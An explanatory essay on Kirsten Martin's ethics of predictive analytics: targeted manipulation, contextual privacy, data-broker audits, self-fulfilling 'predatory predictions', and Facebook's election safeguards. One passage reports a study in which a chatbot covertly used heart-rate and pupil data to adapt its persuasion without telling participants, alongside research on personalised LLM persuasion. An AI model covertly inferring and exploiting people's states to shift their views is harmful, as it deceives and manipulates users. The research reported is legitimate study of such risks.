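# Kirsten Martin on manipulation, predictive analytics and predatory predictions

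## Kirsten Martin and how firms infer weaknesses from ordinary data

Kirsten Martin is a business ethicist who studies what companies owe to the people whose data they hold. She trained as an industrial engineer at the University of Michigan, earned an MBA and a doctorate at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, and chaired a department at George Washington University. She then moved to the University of Notre Dame, where she held a chair in technology ethics and directed the Technology Ethics Center from 2021 to 2023. She became dean of Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy on July 1, 2025, as the university announced in *Kirsten Martin Appointed the H. John Heinz III Dean*, and she is still on the university's list of deans.

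Much of Martin's work since 2022 concerns predictive analytics, the use of statistical models to predict a person's traits or behaviour from data about that person and others. Firms use these models to infer things people have not disclosed, sometimes including weaknesses such as debt, illness or addiction. Martin argues that a firm can wrong people by acting on such inferences even if it acquired the underlying data legitimately.

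Martin develops the argument across five works. In *Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice* (2022), a law-journal article, she asks how companies came to know enough about strangers to steer their decisions covertly, and how the law should govern those companies. Her textbook *Ethics of Data and Analytics*, from the same year, includes a case on Facebook about what a company is responsible for when its algorithms favour posts that keep users clicking and commenting. In *Predatory predictions and the ethics of predictive analytics* (2023), she asks whether a firm can profit from wrongly labelling people for a costly treatment that then makes the label seem correct. *Platforms, Privacy, and the Honeypot Problem* (2023) concerns antitrust law and whether users keep any privacy interest in data that a dominant platform has collected from them. The journal dates the symposium issue 2023, but Martin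 cites a manuscript from November of that year, so the essay is unlikely to have appeared much before 2024. The most recent work is *No Cookies For You!* (2025), which Martin wrote with the privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum and the computer scientist Vitaly Shmatikov. They ask whether the techniques that large technology companies present as "privacy-enhancing" match what users expect.

### How a purchase becomes a prediction

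People leave traces when they search, shop or carry a phone from place to place. Martin follows the legal scholar Dennis Hirsch in calling these ordinary traces surface data, and the more sensitive material that a model can infer from them latent information. In *From Individual Control to Social Protection*, Hirsch (2020) argues against the idea that notice and choice give people control over their data. He argues that individuals cannot understand how firms get from surface data to latent information, and so cannot make a meaningful choice about sharing the surface data. Firms can also learn about some weaknesses without inferring them. Someone who searches for gambling sites, or for the symptoms of teenage depression, has nearly stated the problem outright, and Martin counts such direct tracking alongside inference.

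Websites and apps record some data themselves and also let in trackers, which send data to outside companies. A common tracking tool is the third-party cookie, a small file that lets an outside company recognise the same browser on different sites. Google planned for years to remove these cookies from Chrome, which carries roughly two-thirds of the world's web traffic. It dropped the plan in July 2024 and, according to The National Law Review, confirmed the reversal in April 2025.

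The records then go to companies that pool them. Lauren Scholz, another legal scholar, calls firms that trade in consumer data behind the scenes "data traffickers." Martin uses the term for any company that holds data on individuals but has no relationship with them, such as a data broker or an ad network (a company that places advertisements on other companies' sites). The missing relationship matters to Martin because it removes a market check: people who dislike how such a company behaves can't take their business elsewhere, as they could with a store.

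To show the scale of the data trade, Martin quotes figures on the broker Acxiom from a March 2019 *Fast Company* article. Acxiom offered up to 3,000 attributes on 700 million people, and a year later up to 10,000 attributes on 2.5 billion. Multiplying attributes by people gives a maximum that rose from about 2 trillion data points to 25 trillion. These figures are more than seven years old, cover only one firm, and measure the size of its files, not their accuracy.

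A firm has to compare pooled records before it can use them to predict anything. Greenstein, in *At the Mercy of Prediction in the Age of Predictive Models*, describes a predictive model as a record of how predictor data relate to behaviour, which a firm can apply to new people, such as loan applicants. An analyst takes past customers whose outcomes are known, looks for the traces that went with each outcome, and checks a newcomer for the same traces. Mühlhoff (2022), in *Predictive privacy and collective data protection*, points out that the data on these other people can be anonymous. A person who keeps quiet about her health or income is therefore little protected if many people with similar habits have supplied the data behind the pattern.

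Martin repeats Hirsch's example that buying anti-scuff furniture pads can help predict whether someone will default on a credit card. The example comes from a study by the retailer Canadian Tire, which the journalist Charles Duhigg dated to 2002 in an interview with Marketplace (2009). Cardholders who bought felt pads for their chair legs almost never missed a payment, according to the privacy blog TeachPrivacy. The Daily Beast's *How Visa Predicts Divorce* also associates the pads with reliable payment. Missed payments were associated with buying cheap motor oil or chrome-skull car accessories, and with spending at Sharx, a Montreal pool bar, where 47 percent of the patrons who paid with the store's card went on to miss four payments within a year.

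A lender could turn such a finding into a score. Suppose 5 percent of its past cardholders missed several payments, compared with 10 percent of those who bought cheap oil and 1 percent of those who bought felt pads. If a new cardholder buys the oil, a model based on these figures gives her a score of 10 percent, double the average, before the lender knows anything about how she pays her bills. The lender could then raise her interest rate or cut her credit limit, and an advertiser with the same score could show her payday loans. Yet nine in ten people with her score will never miss those payments, so a score that is accurate about the group can still be a poor reason to treat her as a defaulter. A working model would weigh hundreds of pieces of data at once, so buying felt pads might lower her score. The model could also bring cheaper credit to customers who buy the pads.

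Canadian Tire is a mild example in one respect, because the company was studying its own cardholders, who could have cancelled their cards. Martin worries about a longer chain, in which a person visits a site they trust, a tracker on that site collects their data, a broker assembles the profile, an ad network picks the target, and another site shows the person the advertisement. By then the person has no way of knowing who holds which information about them.

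Martin cites a 2017 ranking of the most expensive keywords in Google's advertising system to show that advertisers will pay for this kind of knowledge. "Bail bonds" came second, payday loans seventh and "rehab" eleventh. The list only partly supports her, because "plumber" and "termites" also made the top twenty, which suggests that advertisers pay for urgency at least as much as for weakness. People also type search terms themselves, so the prices of those terms are weak evidence about the market for inferences.

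AI systems can now draw inferences from the contents of a single phone. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), researchers asked participants to install an app, PRIVA-SEE, and give it access to their calendars, contacts, locations and a limited number of photos. Participants then saw what the system had inferred about them, which could improve their understanding and make them less willing to grant access. This is some evidence for Hirsch's claim, because people who already knew what could be inferred from their calendars would have had little reason to change their minds. The researchers recommend that users be asked to consent separately to data access and to inference.

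### Privacy as concealment and as contextual integrity

Martin blames the definition of privacy as concealment for letting strangers collect all this data. Under that definition, only hidden information is private, so disclosure ends any privacy interest. She traces it to economists' debates of the late 1970s and early 1980s, particularly the work of Richard Posner and George Stigler. The definition appealed to economists because a person either conceals a fact or reveals it, which is easy to model. It also made privacy look wasteful, since markets depend on information. Posner thought even the marriage "market" sorted people less efficiently when one spouse hid something material from the other.

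According to Martin, the argument rested on assumptions that were reasonable at the time. Posner and Stigler assumed that surveillance was too expensive for firms to do without good reason, and that storing and retrieving a customer's information was more expensive than asking for it again. They also expected decision makers to ignore irrelevant facts, and firms that pried too far to lose customers or end up with weaker employees. Storage is now cheap, so the assumptions about cost no longer hold. Data traffickers do not face the expected penalty, because the people they track are not their customers. Very few facts are still irrelevant when a model can use even data about chair pads.

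Research on the "privacy paradox" still relies on the view that privacy means concealment. People tell survey-takers that they value privacy, then hand over an email address for a chance to win a prize, and some researchers conclude that they don't care much about privacy. Martin argues that these actions are contradictory only if disclosing a fact means giving up every claim about what happens to it next. By the same logic, she remarks, one could find a "discrimination paradox" in women who object to discrimination and still go to work for companies. She considers the privacy paradox the most dangerous product of the concealment view because firms use it to justify collecting more data.

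Martin's alternative comes from Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the context in which it was shared. In the honeypot essay, Martin describes a flow by its context, the type of information, the actors, the conditions under which the information passes between them, and how they use it. A change in any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. For example, a laboratory may send a patient's test result to her doctor, but sending the same result to her employer breaks the norms.

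The two definitions lead to different conclusions in ordinary situations. Martin observes that people do not usually tell a car salesperson how badly their current car is running, because the salesperson could use it against them. But they do tell their mechanic. Suppose a driver tells her mechanic that her car will not last the winter and that she has just taken on a second mortgage, and the mechanic passes this on to the dealership where she plans to shop. On the concealment view, she has no complaint about privacy, because she gave the information away freely. Under contextual integrity, she does have a complaint, because she shared the facts to get her car repaired and the mechanic passed them to someone who will use them to set her a price. The mechanic could have told a parts supplier about the failing gearbox without wronging her, since that would have served the repair.

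Contextual integrity is harder to apply than a test of whether a fact is hidden, because the norms of a context may be vague or disputed, especially for services only a few years old. Martin answers that each platform declares a context, such as dating or professional networking, and that uses of data which further that context are appropriate. She also uses surveys to find out which norms people hold.

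### Arguments, cases and surveys

Martin's conceptual arguments start from definitions. If covertly using someone's vulnerabilities to steer their decisions undermines choice, then every practice that fits this description does so, whatever the technology. Such arguments can show what would be wrong with a practice and which safeguards would address it, but not how many firms engage in it or how often they succeed.

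A case study documents at least one real instance of a practice and the incentives behind it. The Canadian Tire study shows that shopping habits correlated with missed payments in one retailer's records from around 2002. Other evidence is needed to tell whether the same clues would work for another lender, or how many lenders look for them. The cases that become public are also unrepresentative, because a company's scandals get more reporting than its routine practices.

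To learn what users expect, Martin and her co-authors use factorial vignette studies, surveys in which respondents rate short scenarios whose details vary at random. One version might describe a music app that infers a listener's mood to suggest songs, and another might have the app sell the same inference to an insurer. Because respondents receive versions at random, the difference between the average ratings estimates the effect of that one detail. An earlier survey, *Measuring Privacy* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2015), found that people's ratings of how "sensitive" a kind of information is change with the context and the use. Answers to a general poll question about "health data" therefore depend partly on the situation each respondent imagines. Vignettes guard against this problem by describing the situation.

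Even a well-designed vignette study records what people say about a described situation, and they may act differently in a real one. Their expectations may also depend on what they think is normal. In *Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance*, Rader (2023) ran a vignette experiment with 746 participants on technologies that can infer things people might not want to disclose. Participants' stated choices to use these technologies were influenced by their beliefs about what others do and approve of. They still reported concern about privacy, and were less inclined to use a device when its inferences were more invasive. But if people accept a practice partly because they believe everyone else has, they could rate it as more acceptable as it spreads, even if it is just as harmful as before.

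## The conceptual argument against targeted manipulation

In *Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice*, Martin defines targeted manipulation as covertly using a specific person's vulnerabilities to steer their decision towards the manipulator's interests, which must diverge from that person's own. She draws on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), whose *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as covert influence that uses information technology to exploit weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Their definition does not mention diverging interests.

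Calo (2014) warned that firms could find, and even trigger, vulnerabilities in individual consumers. Martin takes up that warning but sets aside most nudges and "dark patterns" (interfaces that push users in general towards a particular choice), because they count as targeted manipulation only if a firm tailors them to one person's vulnerability.

### The three conditions

A vulnerability can be lasting, like a child's inexperience, or temporary, like a client's after confiding in a lawyer. It also has to be specific. Martin contrasts an advertisement aimed at fifty-year-old men with one aimed at an anxious parent whose second child is leaving for college in California. Narrow targeting also keeps the advertisement from people who might notice what is wrong with it.

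Martin explains covertness by imagining an advertisement with the message "we think you are a diabetic and particularly tired right now." Anyone who read that would probably be offended and find the offer easier to refuse. An ordinary soft-drink advertisement can work even though viewers know it is meant to sell them a drink and can dispute its claims. Without that message, the diabetic also knows that someone is selling a drink, but not why the advertisement has appeared at that moment.

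The condition about interests excludes some hidden targeting from the definition. Suppose a clinic infers that a woman drinks too much and advertises treatment to her on a bad evening. Her interests and the clinic's largely coincide if she wants to stop and the treatment suits her, but not if the clinic knows that its treatment is useless. But every seller would like a higher price than the buyer wants to pay, so the condition needs a threshold to separate manipulation from ordinary bargaining, and the definition has none.

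Martin compares manipulation with three other ways of influencing a decision:

| | Manipulation | Coercion | Fraud | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims to subvert the target's interests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden from the target | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Undermines decision-making | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exploits a vulnerability | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The comparison supports her view that manipulation belongs with coercion and fraud, which the law already polices. But it conflicts with her text. She writes that manipulation "uniquely" uses vulnerabilities to subvert decisions, while in the table coercion exploits them too. The two could be reconciled if only manipulation combines a vulnerability with concealment. The table could also be read as listing what each tactic needs to work. On that reading, the text is right and the entry for coercion is wrong, because a robber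 with a gun needs no special weakness in the victim. This would also explain the "no" for fraud, since a good enough lie can fool anyone, even though swindlers often do pick vulnerable people.

### Three rival definitions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Martin objects that few people make decisions in the way researchers call rational, so almost any decision could count as manipulated. She cites experiments in which autistic participants made more consistent choices than other people, which suggests that the usual standard of rationality excludes the majority. Sunstein says manipulation is plausibly pervasive, and Martin thinks such a broad concept makes covert targeting look harmless and impossible to govern.

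Sunstein could answer that his test applies to the influence, not to the quality of the resulting decision, and that the word "sufficiently" sets a threshold. A wide definition of manipulation also doesn't require an equally wide law, since lying is pervasive too and the law punishes only some lies.

Tal Zarsky, another legal scholar, treats manipulation as influence that firms exert in a socially unacceptable manner. Martin takes this as a test of whether the manipulator's goal is undesirable, and replies that manipulation is wrong whatever the goal, because it stops people from authoring their own decisions. But the words she quotes from Zarsky concern the manner of the influence, so he could say that she has misread his test. He could also point out that Martin relies on social norms herself, because her social-contract approach to privacy judges a use of data by the norms of the community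 in which people shared it. A stronger objection to Zarsky is that norms can change to fit practice, so by his definition a tactic could stop being manipulation simply by becoming common.

The philosopher Robert Noggle judges manipulation by the influencer's own standards. He thinks people manipulate when they influence others in ways they could not themselves accept, but not when they sincerely offer what they take to be true, relevant and appropriate. Martin thinks almost nobody would fail this test, since manipulators often believe they are helping. Marketers do defend targeting as helpful, and one trade group, the Network Advertising Initiative, argues that targeting pays for free services.

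Noggle can rightly reply that sincerity depends on what someone believes, whatever they admit, and that courts regularly infer intent from documents and conduct. Martin's condition about interests faces the same difficulty, since a firm that claims to be sincere will also claim that its interests match those of its customers.

### Choice-as-consent

Economists commonly assume that a market choice expresses the chooser's preferences and so counts as agreement to the deal, an assumption Martin calls choice-as-consent. When someone chooses a mortgage lender, for example, her choice should reflect how she weighs the interest rate against speed and service. But if the lender has inferred that she is about to divorce, and makes its offer in the week when she is least able to compare lenders, her choice is poor evidence of what she prefers.

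Martin argues that manipulation damages three things that free choice protects. The first is autonomy. She cites the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that manipulation, like coercion, subjects one person's will to another's. The second is efficiency. As Friedrich Hayek argued, individuals know things about their own circumstances that nobody else does, and a sale that reflects the seller's plans wastes that knowledge. The third is the legitimacy of markets, which depends on millions of separate transactions being voluntary and weakens as more of them are manipulated.

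A regulator should therefore not have to prove that a consumer lost money or fell ill. A manipulated buyer may end up liking the product even though the decision was not their own. But only the argument from autonomy is fully independent of results. The damage to efficiency and legitimacy depends on how many decisions firms change, and a failed attempt, though disrespectful, leaves the target's choice intact.

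This argument from efficiency is also in tension with Martin's reply to Sunstein. It assumes that people are decent judges of their own interests, but she tells Sunstein that few people choose rationally. She can hold both views if people only have to judge their interests better than a covert advertiser would.

### Regulating the position to manipulate

Martin's main proposal is to regulate every firm in a position to manipulate, rather than look for individual acts of manipulation. A firm is in that position if it knows people's weaknesses and has access to their decisions. Individual acts are hard to police because targets cannot report a tactic they have not noticed, and because websites, trackers, brokers and ad networks each do part of the manipulation. The harms are also often too dispersed for laws that require a specific injury, such as the US Federal Trade Commission's rule against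 unfair practices.

Offline, the law already imposes professional duties on lawyers and doctors, because they learn a client's weaknesses and are present when the client decides. These duties apply from the start, before anyone has abused the knowledge. Businesses similarly use contracts and non-disclosure agreements to protect themselves before they share forecasts with a supplier. Data traffickers can know more about a person than that person's doctor does, yet owe the person no such duty. Martin blames this on the idea that disclosed information is no longer private.

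The comparison is imperfect because a lawyer both knows the client and has access to them, but online, a data broker may hold the profile and an ad network may control who sees the advertisement. Martin therefore puts duties on several kinds of company.

Martin's first remedy is an annual outside audit of data traffickers. They would have to follow "data integrity" principles modelled on Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, the standards behind US company accounts. Each firm would document how it uses individuals' data, and a professional data scientist would lead the audit. The duty would not depend on an injury, a complaint or a relationship with the consumer. Martin also expects it to avoid some of the First Amendment free-speech challenges that laws restricting data use tend to attract.

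Martin would also make websites and apps responsible for the third parties they allow in to collect users' data or target users with content. A site would have to check that its trackers and advertisers had passed their audits and met the site's own obligations to its users. Otherwise, stricter duties on sites could encourage them to outsource their worst practices. US health-privacy rules already require hospitals and insurers to bind their business partners to security duties by contract.

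However, the accounting model doesn't settle when a use of data serves the person it describes. Auditors of a data broker would need rules for this as definite as accountants' detailed rules for when a company may record a sale as revenue, but people disagree about it far more than about revenue.

Khan and Pozen (2019) raised a deeper objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, a response to Jack Balkin's proposal that online platforms should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, much as doctors and lawyers do. They argued that a company whose business depends on pervasive surveillance cannot be loyal to its users, because it has a permanent conflict of interest with them. In a passage quoted in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), they wrote that Balkin's model would solve at most a small fraction of the problems with platforms, and only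 by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders, the principles of fiduciary law, or both. They also feared that the model would make people complacent about platforms' power and lead them to give up on stronger public regulation.

Martin replies that it is enough for her argument that data traffickers' interests can diverge from consumers' and that few market forces align the two, so she does not need to settle whether the conflict is permanent. She adds that the objection shows the danger of running a company only to maximise shareholders' wealth.

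This defends her definition well but her audits less well. If an ad network earns much of its money by finding desperate borrowers for payday lenders, an audit could protect the borrowers only by ending that business. Her proposal does improve on Balkin's in one respect, because it covers companies that users have never dealt with or trusted.

### Comparable laws in Europe and California

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright, but it regulates acts and requires actual or likely harm. *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the conditions of Article 5(1)(a). The ban covers marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The aim or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour, and the system must cause significant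 harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the same harm requirement.

An AI system that steers people in debt towards ruinous loans might meet these conditions. Selling one soft drink to a tired diabetic probably would not, although it is close to Martin's central example. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, Commission guidelines from February 2025 also describe using AI to personalise advertisements as "not inherently manipulative", as long as it does not exploit vulnerabilities or use manipulative techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even without intent to manipulate, which makes it broader in one respect than Martin's definition.

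The bans have applied since February 2, 2025. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement. It said authorities had been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives the date as August 2, 2026. Most member states told the Commission that they saw no need yet to change the list of banned practices, partly because they had little experience of applying it.

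California's Delete Act is closer to Martin's audits. JD Supra's *California Is Going for Broke(r)* says the act covers businesses that knowingly collect and sell personal information about consumers with whom they have no direct relationship. This is nearly Martin's definition of a data trafficker. From January 1, 2028, these businesses must undergo an independent audit every three years, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack. They must give the report to the state's privacy agency within five business days of a written request.

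Inside Privacy's *California Amends Data Broker Law* notes that these audits check whether brokers have complied with the law's deletion requirements. A broker could therefore sell a list of likely gambling addicts and still pass, as long as it had properly handled deletion requests. Martin wanted annual audits that examined what firms do with the data of people who have never heard of those firms.

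### Whether targeting weaknesses works

Martin writes that Facebook offered advertisers the ability to target "psychologically vulnerable" teenagers, citing a 2017 *Wired* article. The story began with a leaked document. According to The Drum (2017), *The Australian* reported that the document showed how Facebook could tell from posts and engagement when people as young as 14 felt "overwhelmed", "anxious" or "a failure". Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* that it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. It admitted that the research had bypassed its review process.

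Facebook had an obvious interest in denying the story, but the two accounts together show only that it analysed young people's emotions and shared the results with at least one advertiser. This is some evidence that Facebook was in a position to manipulate, but not enough to support Martin's statement that it offered the targeting.

Her own footnotes also contain evidence that personal targeting can fail. In one experiment, fitting privacy nudges to people's psychological traits had no effect on how much they disclosed. Other researchers blended a person's face with a model's, expecting people to trust the result more than a stranger's face, but early experiments found no effect on behaviour. She also reports that retargeted advertisements, which show people products they have already viewed, did worse on average than generic ones.

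Newer experiments with language models have had mixed results. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four studies by Matz and colleagues from 2024, with 1,788 participants, in which personalised messages from ChatGPT were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so a firm that infers the wrong weakness may persuade fewer people than it would with a generic message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most studies used the same message for everyone, which leaves the value of tailoring uncertain. Tailoring a message to someone's personality or politics is also quite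 different from offering a payday loan to a person who cannot pay the rent.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that adapted to people without their knowledge. Each of 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and had four conversations with the chatbot, which argued against their opinions on subjects such as education and the cost of living. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the participant's heart rate and pupil size, and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it without saying so. The researchers revealed the sensing halfway through.

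Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without. Over the whole experiment, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. The body data may not have caused these differences, because the conversations without sensing also lacked the instructions to infer and adapt.

After the disclosure, the gap in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. This fits Martin's claim that manipulation depends on concealment, although the disclosure always came at the same point, so fatigue or familiarity could also explain the drop. But Wei and colleagues found no clear evidence that disclosure reduced the effect of sensing on participants' opinions, and with 24 people they could easily have missed a reduction. If people's opinions still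 shift after a warning, the specific notices that Martin suggests as a further safeguard, such as "We placed this ad because we think you are a gambler", would protect them less than her diabetic example implies.

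## Predatory predictions and Facebook's recommendation algorithms

Targeted manipulation works by hiding something from one person. In two other works, Martin examines how firms judge whether their systems succeed. A lender might judge a model by how many of the people it flagged later defaulted, and a social network might judge its feed by how much users click and comment. Either number can rise, to the firm's benefit, while the system harms other people.

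### How a penalty can confirm a prediction

In the 2023 paper on predatory predictions, Martin argues that firms can have a market incentive to inflate their true positives, the people a model flagged who then did what it predicted. A firm does this by labeling too many people as needing a penalizing treatment, such as a higher interest rate or dismissal. The treatment then causes the predicted outcome, and the firm counts the label as correct.

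An invented example shows how large the error can be. A lender flags 200 borrowers as likely to default and raises their interest rates. Of these, 100 default, so the lender concludes that its model's precision (the share of flagged borrowers who default) is 50 percent. But only 40 would have defaulted at the ordinary rate, so the model's real predictive power is 20 percent. The higher rate caused the other 60 defaults. The remaining 100 borrowers repaid, so the lender can see that it was wrong about them, but only after they have paid the higher interest.

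The lender cannot separate the 40 from the 60 in its own records, because it raised the rate for everyone it flagged. It could test the effect of the higher rate by choosing 50 of the 200 at random, keeping them at the ordinary rate and charging the other 150 more. About 10 of the 50 should default, compared with about 75 of the 150. Since only chance decided who paid more, the gap of 30 percentage points is an estimate of the higher rate's effect. The estimate is rough with so few people, and the 50 could easily produce anywhere from 5 to 15 defaults, but even 15 would be 30 percent, compared with about 50 percent in the other group.

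The lender would also need to know how often unflagged borrowers default. If 5 percent do, the flagged borrowers are four times as risky, and some extra charge may be fair. If 20 percent do, the model has no predictive power.

### Three wrongs and three duties

Martin argues that predatory predictions can deceive stakeholders about a model's accuracy, diminish the individuality of the people it labels, and exert arbitrary power over them. In the example, the 50 percent figure would mislead an investor or a regulator. The lender would treat 160 people as members of a risky group even though they were going to repay. Borrowers who could not get a loan elsewhere would have to accept a rate that the lender could not justify.

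The lender could deny the deception by saying that it forecast defaults at the rate it intended to charge, and that 50 percent was correct for that rate. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* considers a similar proposal, that forecasters should make predictions that tend to make themselves true, and argues that doing so undermines the goals of allocation. The lender flags people to find those who are unlikely to repay, and a forecast that includes the effect of the penalty cannot identify them. A lender that openly explained what its figure meant would deceive nobody, but it would still push the same 60 people into default. The charge of arbitrary power is therefore stronger than the charge of deception.

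Martin argues that firms have three duties. They should distinguish the effect of the treatment from the predictive power of the model, and the random test would let them do this. They should bear more of the cost of labelling someone, for example by compensating borrowers they wrongly flagged. They should also justify both their predictions about individuals and their general use of predictive analytics.

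Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, also put the burden of justification on developers. They discuss systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and then make decisions about those people. They would treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer explains how it avoids a set of recurring flaws.

A firm has little reason to run the random test voluntarily, since it would give up some interest and learn that its model is worse than it looked. Martin's proposed outside audits of data traffickers could require the test, although she designed them to prevent manipulation.

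### When a firm gains from false labels

A lender can profit from raising interest even if the increase causes more defaults, depending on how much each default costs. Suppose each of the 200 borrowers owes $1,000 for a year, and the lender raises the interest from $100 to $400. At the ordinary rate, 160 borrowers pay a total of $16,000 in interest. At the higher rate, 100 borrowers pay $40,000. The lender collects $24,000 more but has 60 more defaults, so the increase is profitable if each default costs it less than $400. A lender that can repossess a car might lose less than that. A lender that loses the whole $1,000 has a strong reason to find out whether the higher rate is causing defaults.

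This profit comes from the interest, and the lender would earn it even if nobody believed the label. Inflated accuracy is worth more to a company that sells predictions and leaves others to deal with the results. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) analyses a fictitious example, a ride-sharing platform that wants to sell an insurer risk scores for drivers. The platform measures risk by how much a driver uses the app while driving. It forecasts each driver's usage a week ahead, then adjusts its notifications during the week to push actual usage towards the forecast. The model looks accurate to the insurer, which compares the forecasts with actual usage, but drivers with high scores have become more dangerous.

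Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a forecast into noise, the square of the model's bias (its systematic error), and variance (how much the forecast would change with different training data). Shmueli and Tafti show that once a platform pushes behaviour, the formula becomes:

expected error = noise under the push + (average effect of the push + bias)² + variance

Suppose some drivers would have used the app for 30 minutes a week and the model forecasts 40. The bias is −10, which adds 100 to the expected squared error. If notifications raise usage by 10 minutes, this added error falls to zero, although the model has not improved.

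The insurer probably could not work out from these results how accurate the model would be without the platform's pushing. Routine A/B tests, which compare two randomly chosen groups of users, would not reveal the scheme, because both groups would contain similar shares of the drivers the platform had pushed. The lender's random test works because it varies the penalty itself.

Shmueli and Tafti give no evidence that any platform does this, but they point out that it could happen by mistake if engineers trained a system by trial and error to minimise prediction error. The strategy also differs from Martin's in whom it hurts. It pushes drivers with low forecasts towards safer behaviour, whereas a penalizing treatment always leaves the person who receives it worse off.

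The mechanism does not need a profit motive, as a medical example shows. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. It reserves the treatment for those a model predicts will live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients it would have helped don't receive it and die sooner, as the model predicted.

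The model then looks better on discrimination, a common measure of how well it ranks patients who have an outcome above those who do not. In some of the researchers' simulations, the score rose by more than 0.1 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also consider a simple setting with two kinds of patients, all of whom used to receive a treatment that helps both kinds. They prove that if doctors now reserve the treatment for those with the better forecast, discrimination cannot fall.

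Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual rates, is a better warning sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. In the invented lender's case, a model that had correctly forecast a 20 percent default rate would now be visibly wrong, because 50 percent defaulted. But if the lender retrained it on the new defaults, the forecast would rise to 50 percent and the warning would disappear.

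Helpful treatments lower a model's measured accuracy. If the lender had cut the rates of its 200 flagged borrowers and only 20 had defaulted, precision would have dropped to 10 percent because the lower rates had prevented defaults. A firm that judged the model by precision alone might abandon it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend judging a medical model by what happens to patients, ideally in a trial that gives some randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients with those of other caregivers.

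### The Amazon driver

Martin's textbook includes a real case in which a firm made the person it judged bear the consequences of possible mistakes. An Amazon driver had delivered packages around Phoenix for four years when Amazon fired him by automated email, because algorithms that tracked his performance had rated it inadequate. According to Notre Dame Stories' *Watching a train wreck* (2023), Amazon knew that automated firing could lead to mistakes and damaging headlines, but decided that trusting the algorithms was cheaper than paying people to investigate, so long as it could easily replace the drivers.

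A wrongful dismissal thus cost Amazon little, while the driver lost his job. If Amazon had to compensate drivers it fired by mistake, investigating first might become cheaper, which is the purpose of Martin's duty to bear more of the cost. But the case fits only part of her definition, because firing drivers does not make them deliver packages badly. It does take away their chance to prove the label wrong, so Amazon cannot learn from later deliveries how many good drivers it has fired, and one driver's story is not enough to estimate that number.

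### Facebook and the 2020 election

The textbook also contains Martin's case study *Recommending an Insurrection*, which Routledge lists in a chapter on the purpose of the corporation. It is about Facebook's role in the months before a crowd stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Martin says that before the 2020 election, social media companies, wary after criticism over misinformation in 2016, put new limits on what they recommended. She says Facebook then "thought the election was over" and, though it knew its algorithms were recommending hate groups, let the recommendations continue because the material "got so much engagement."

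Facebook called its temporary safeguards "break the glass" measures. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021) reports that the company tried to stop suggesting political groups, limited invitations to 100 per person per day, and reduced the visibility of posts that seemed likely to incite violence. After the election, Facebook kept the limits on invitations but scaled back a measure that had reduced the reach of posts its systems predicted would break its rules on violence and hate. When the riot began, it rushed to restore many of the measures it had switched off.

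Facebook disputes that removing safeguards led to the riot. A spokesman said that the measures the company needed stayed in place well into February, and that the attackers and those who encouraged them were responsible. But one safeguard may never have worked properly. Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in October 2020 that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups, and The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) reported that it had not. Martin is therefore right that Facebook relaxed its protections after the vote, but it kept some of them, and part of the failure came earlier.

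Facebook employees examined what went wrong in a report posted internally in March 2021. It leaked in April, and BuzzFeed News published the full text. Notre Dame Stories quotes the report as finding that Facebook "failed to stop an influential movement" from using its platform to help incite the riot, but that sentence is not in the published text. A nearly identical one appears in GigaLaw's news summary, *Internal Facebook Report Says Company Failed to Shut 'Stop the Steal'*. The report says that movements that grew on the platform "helped incite the Capitol Insurrection". It attributes the failure mainly to piecemeal enforcement, in which staff judged groups and pages one at a time and missed the movement connecting them.

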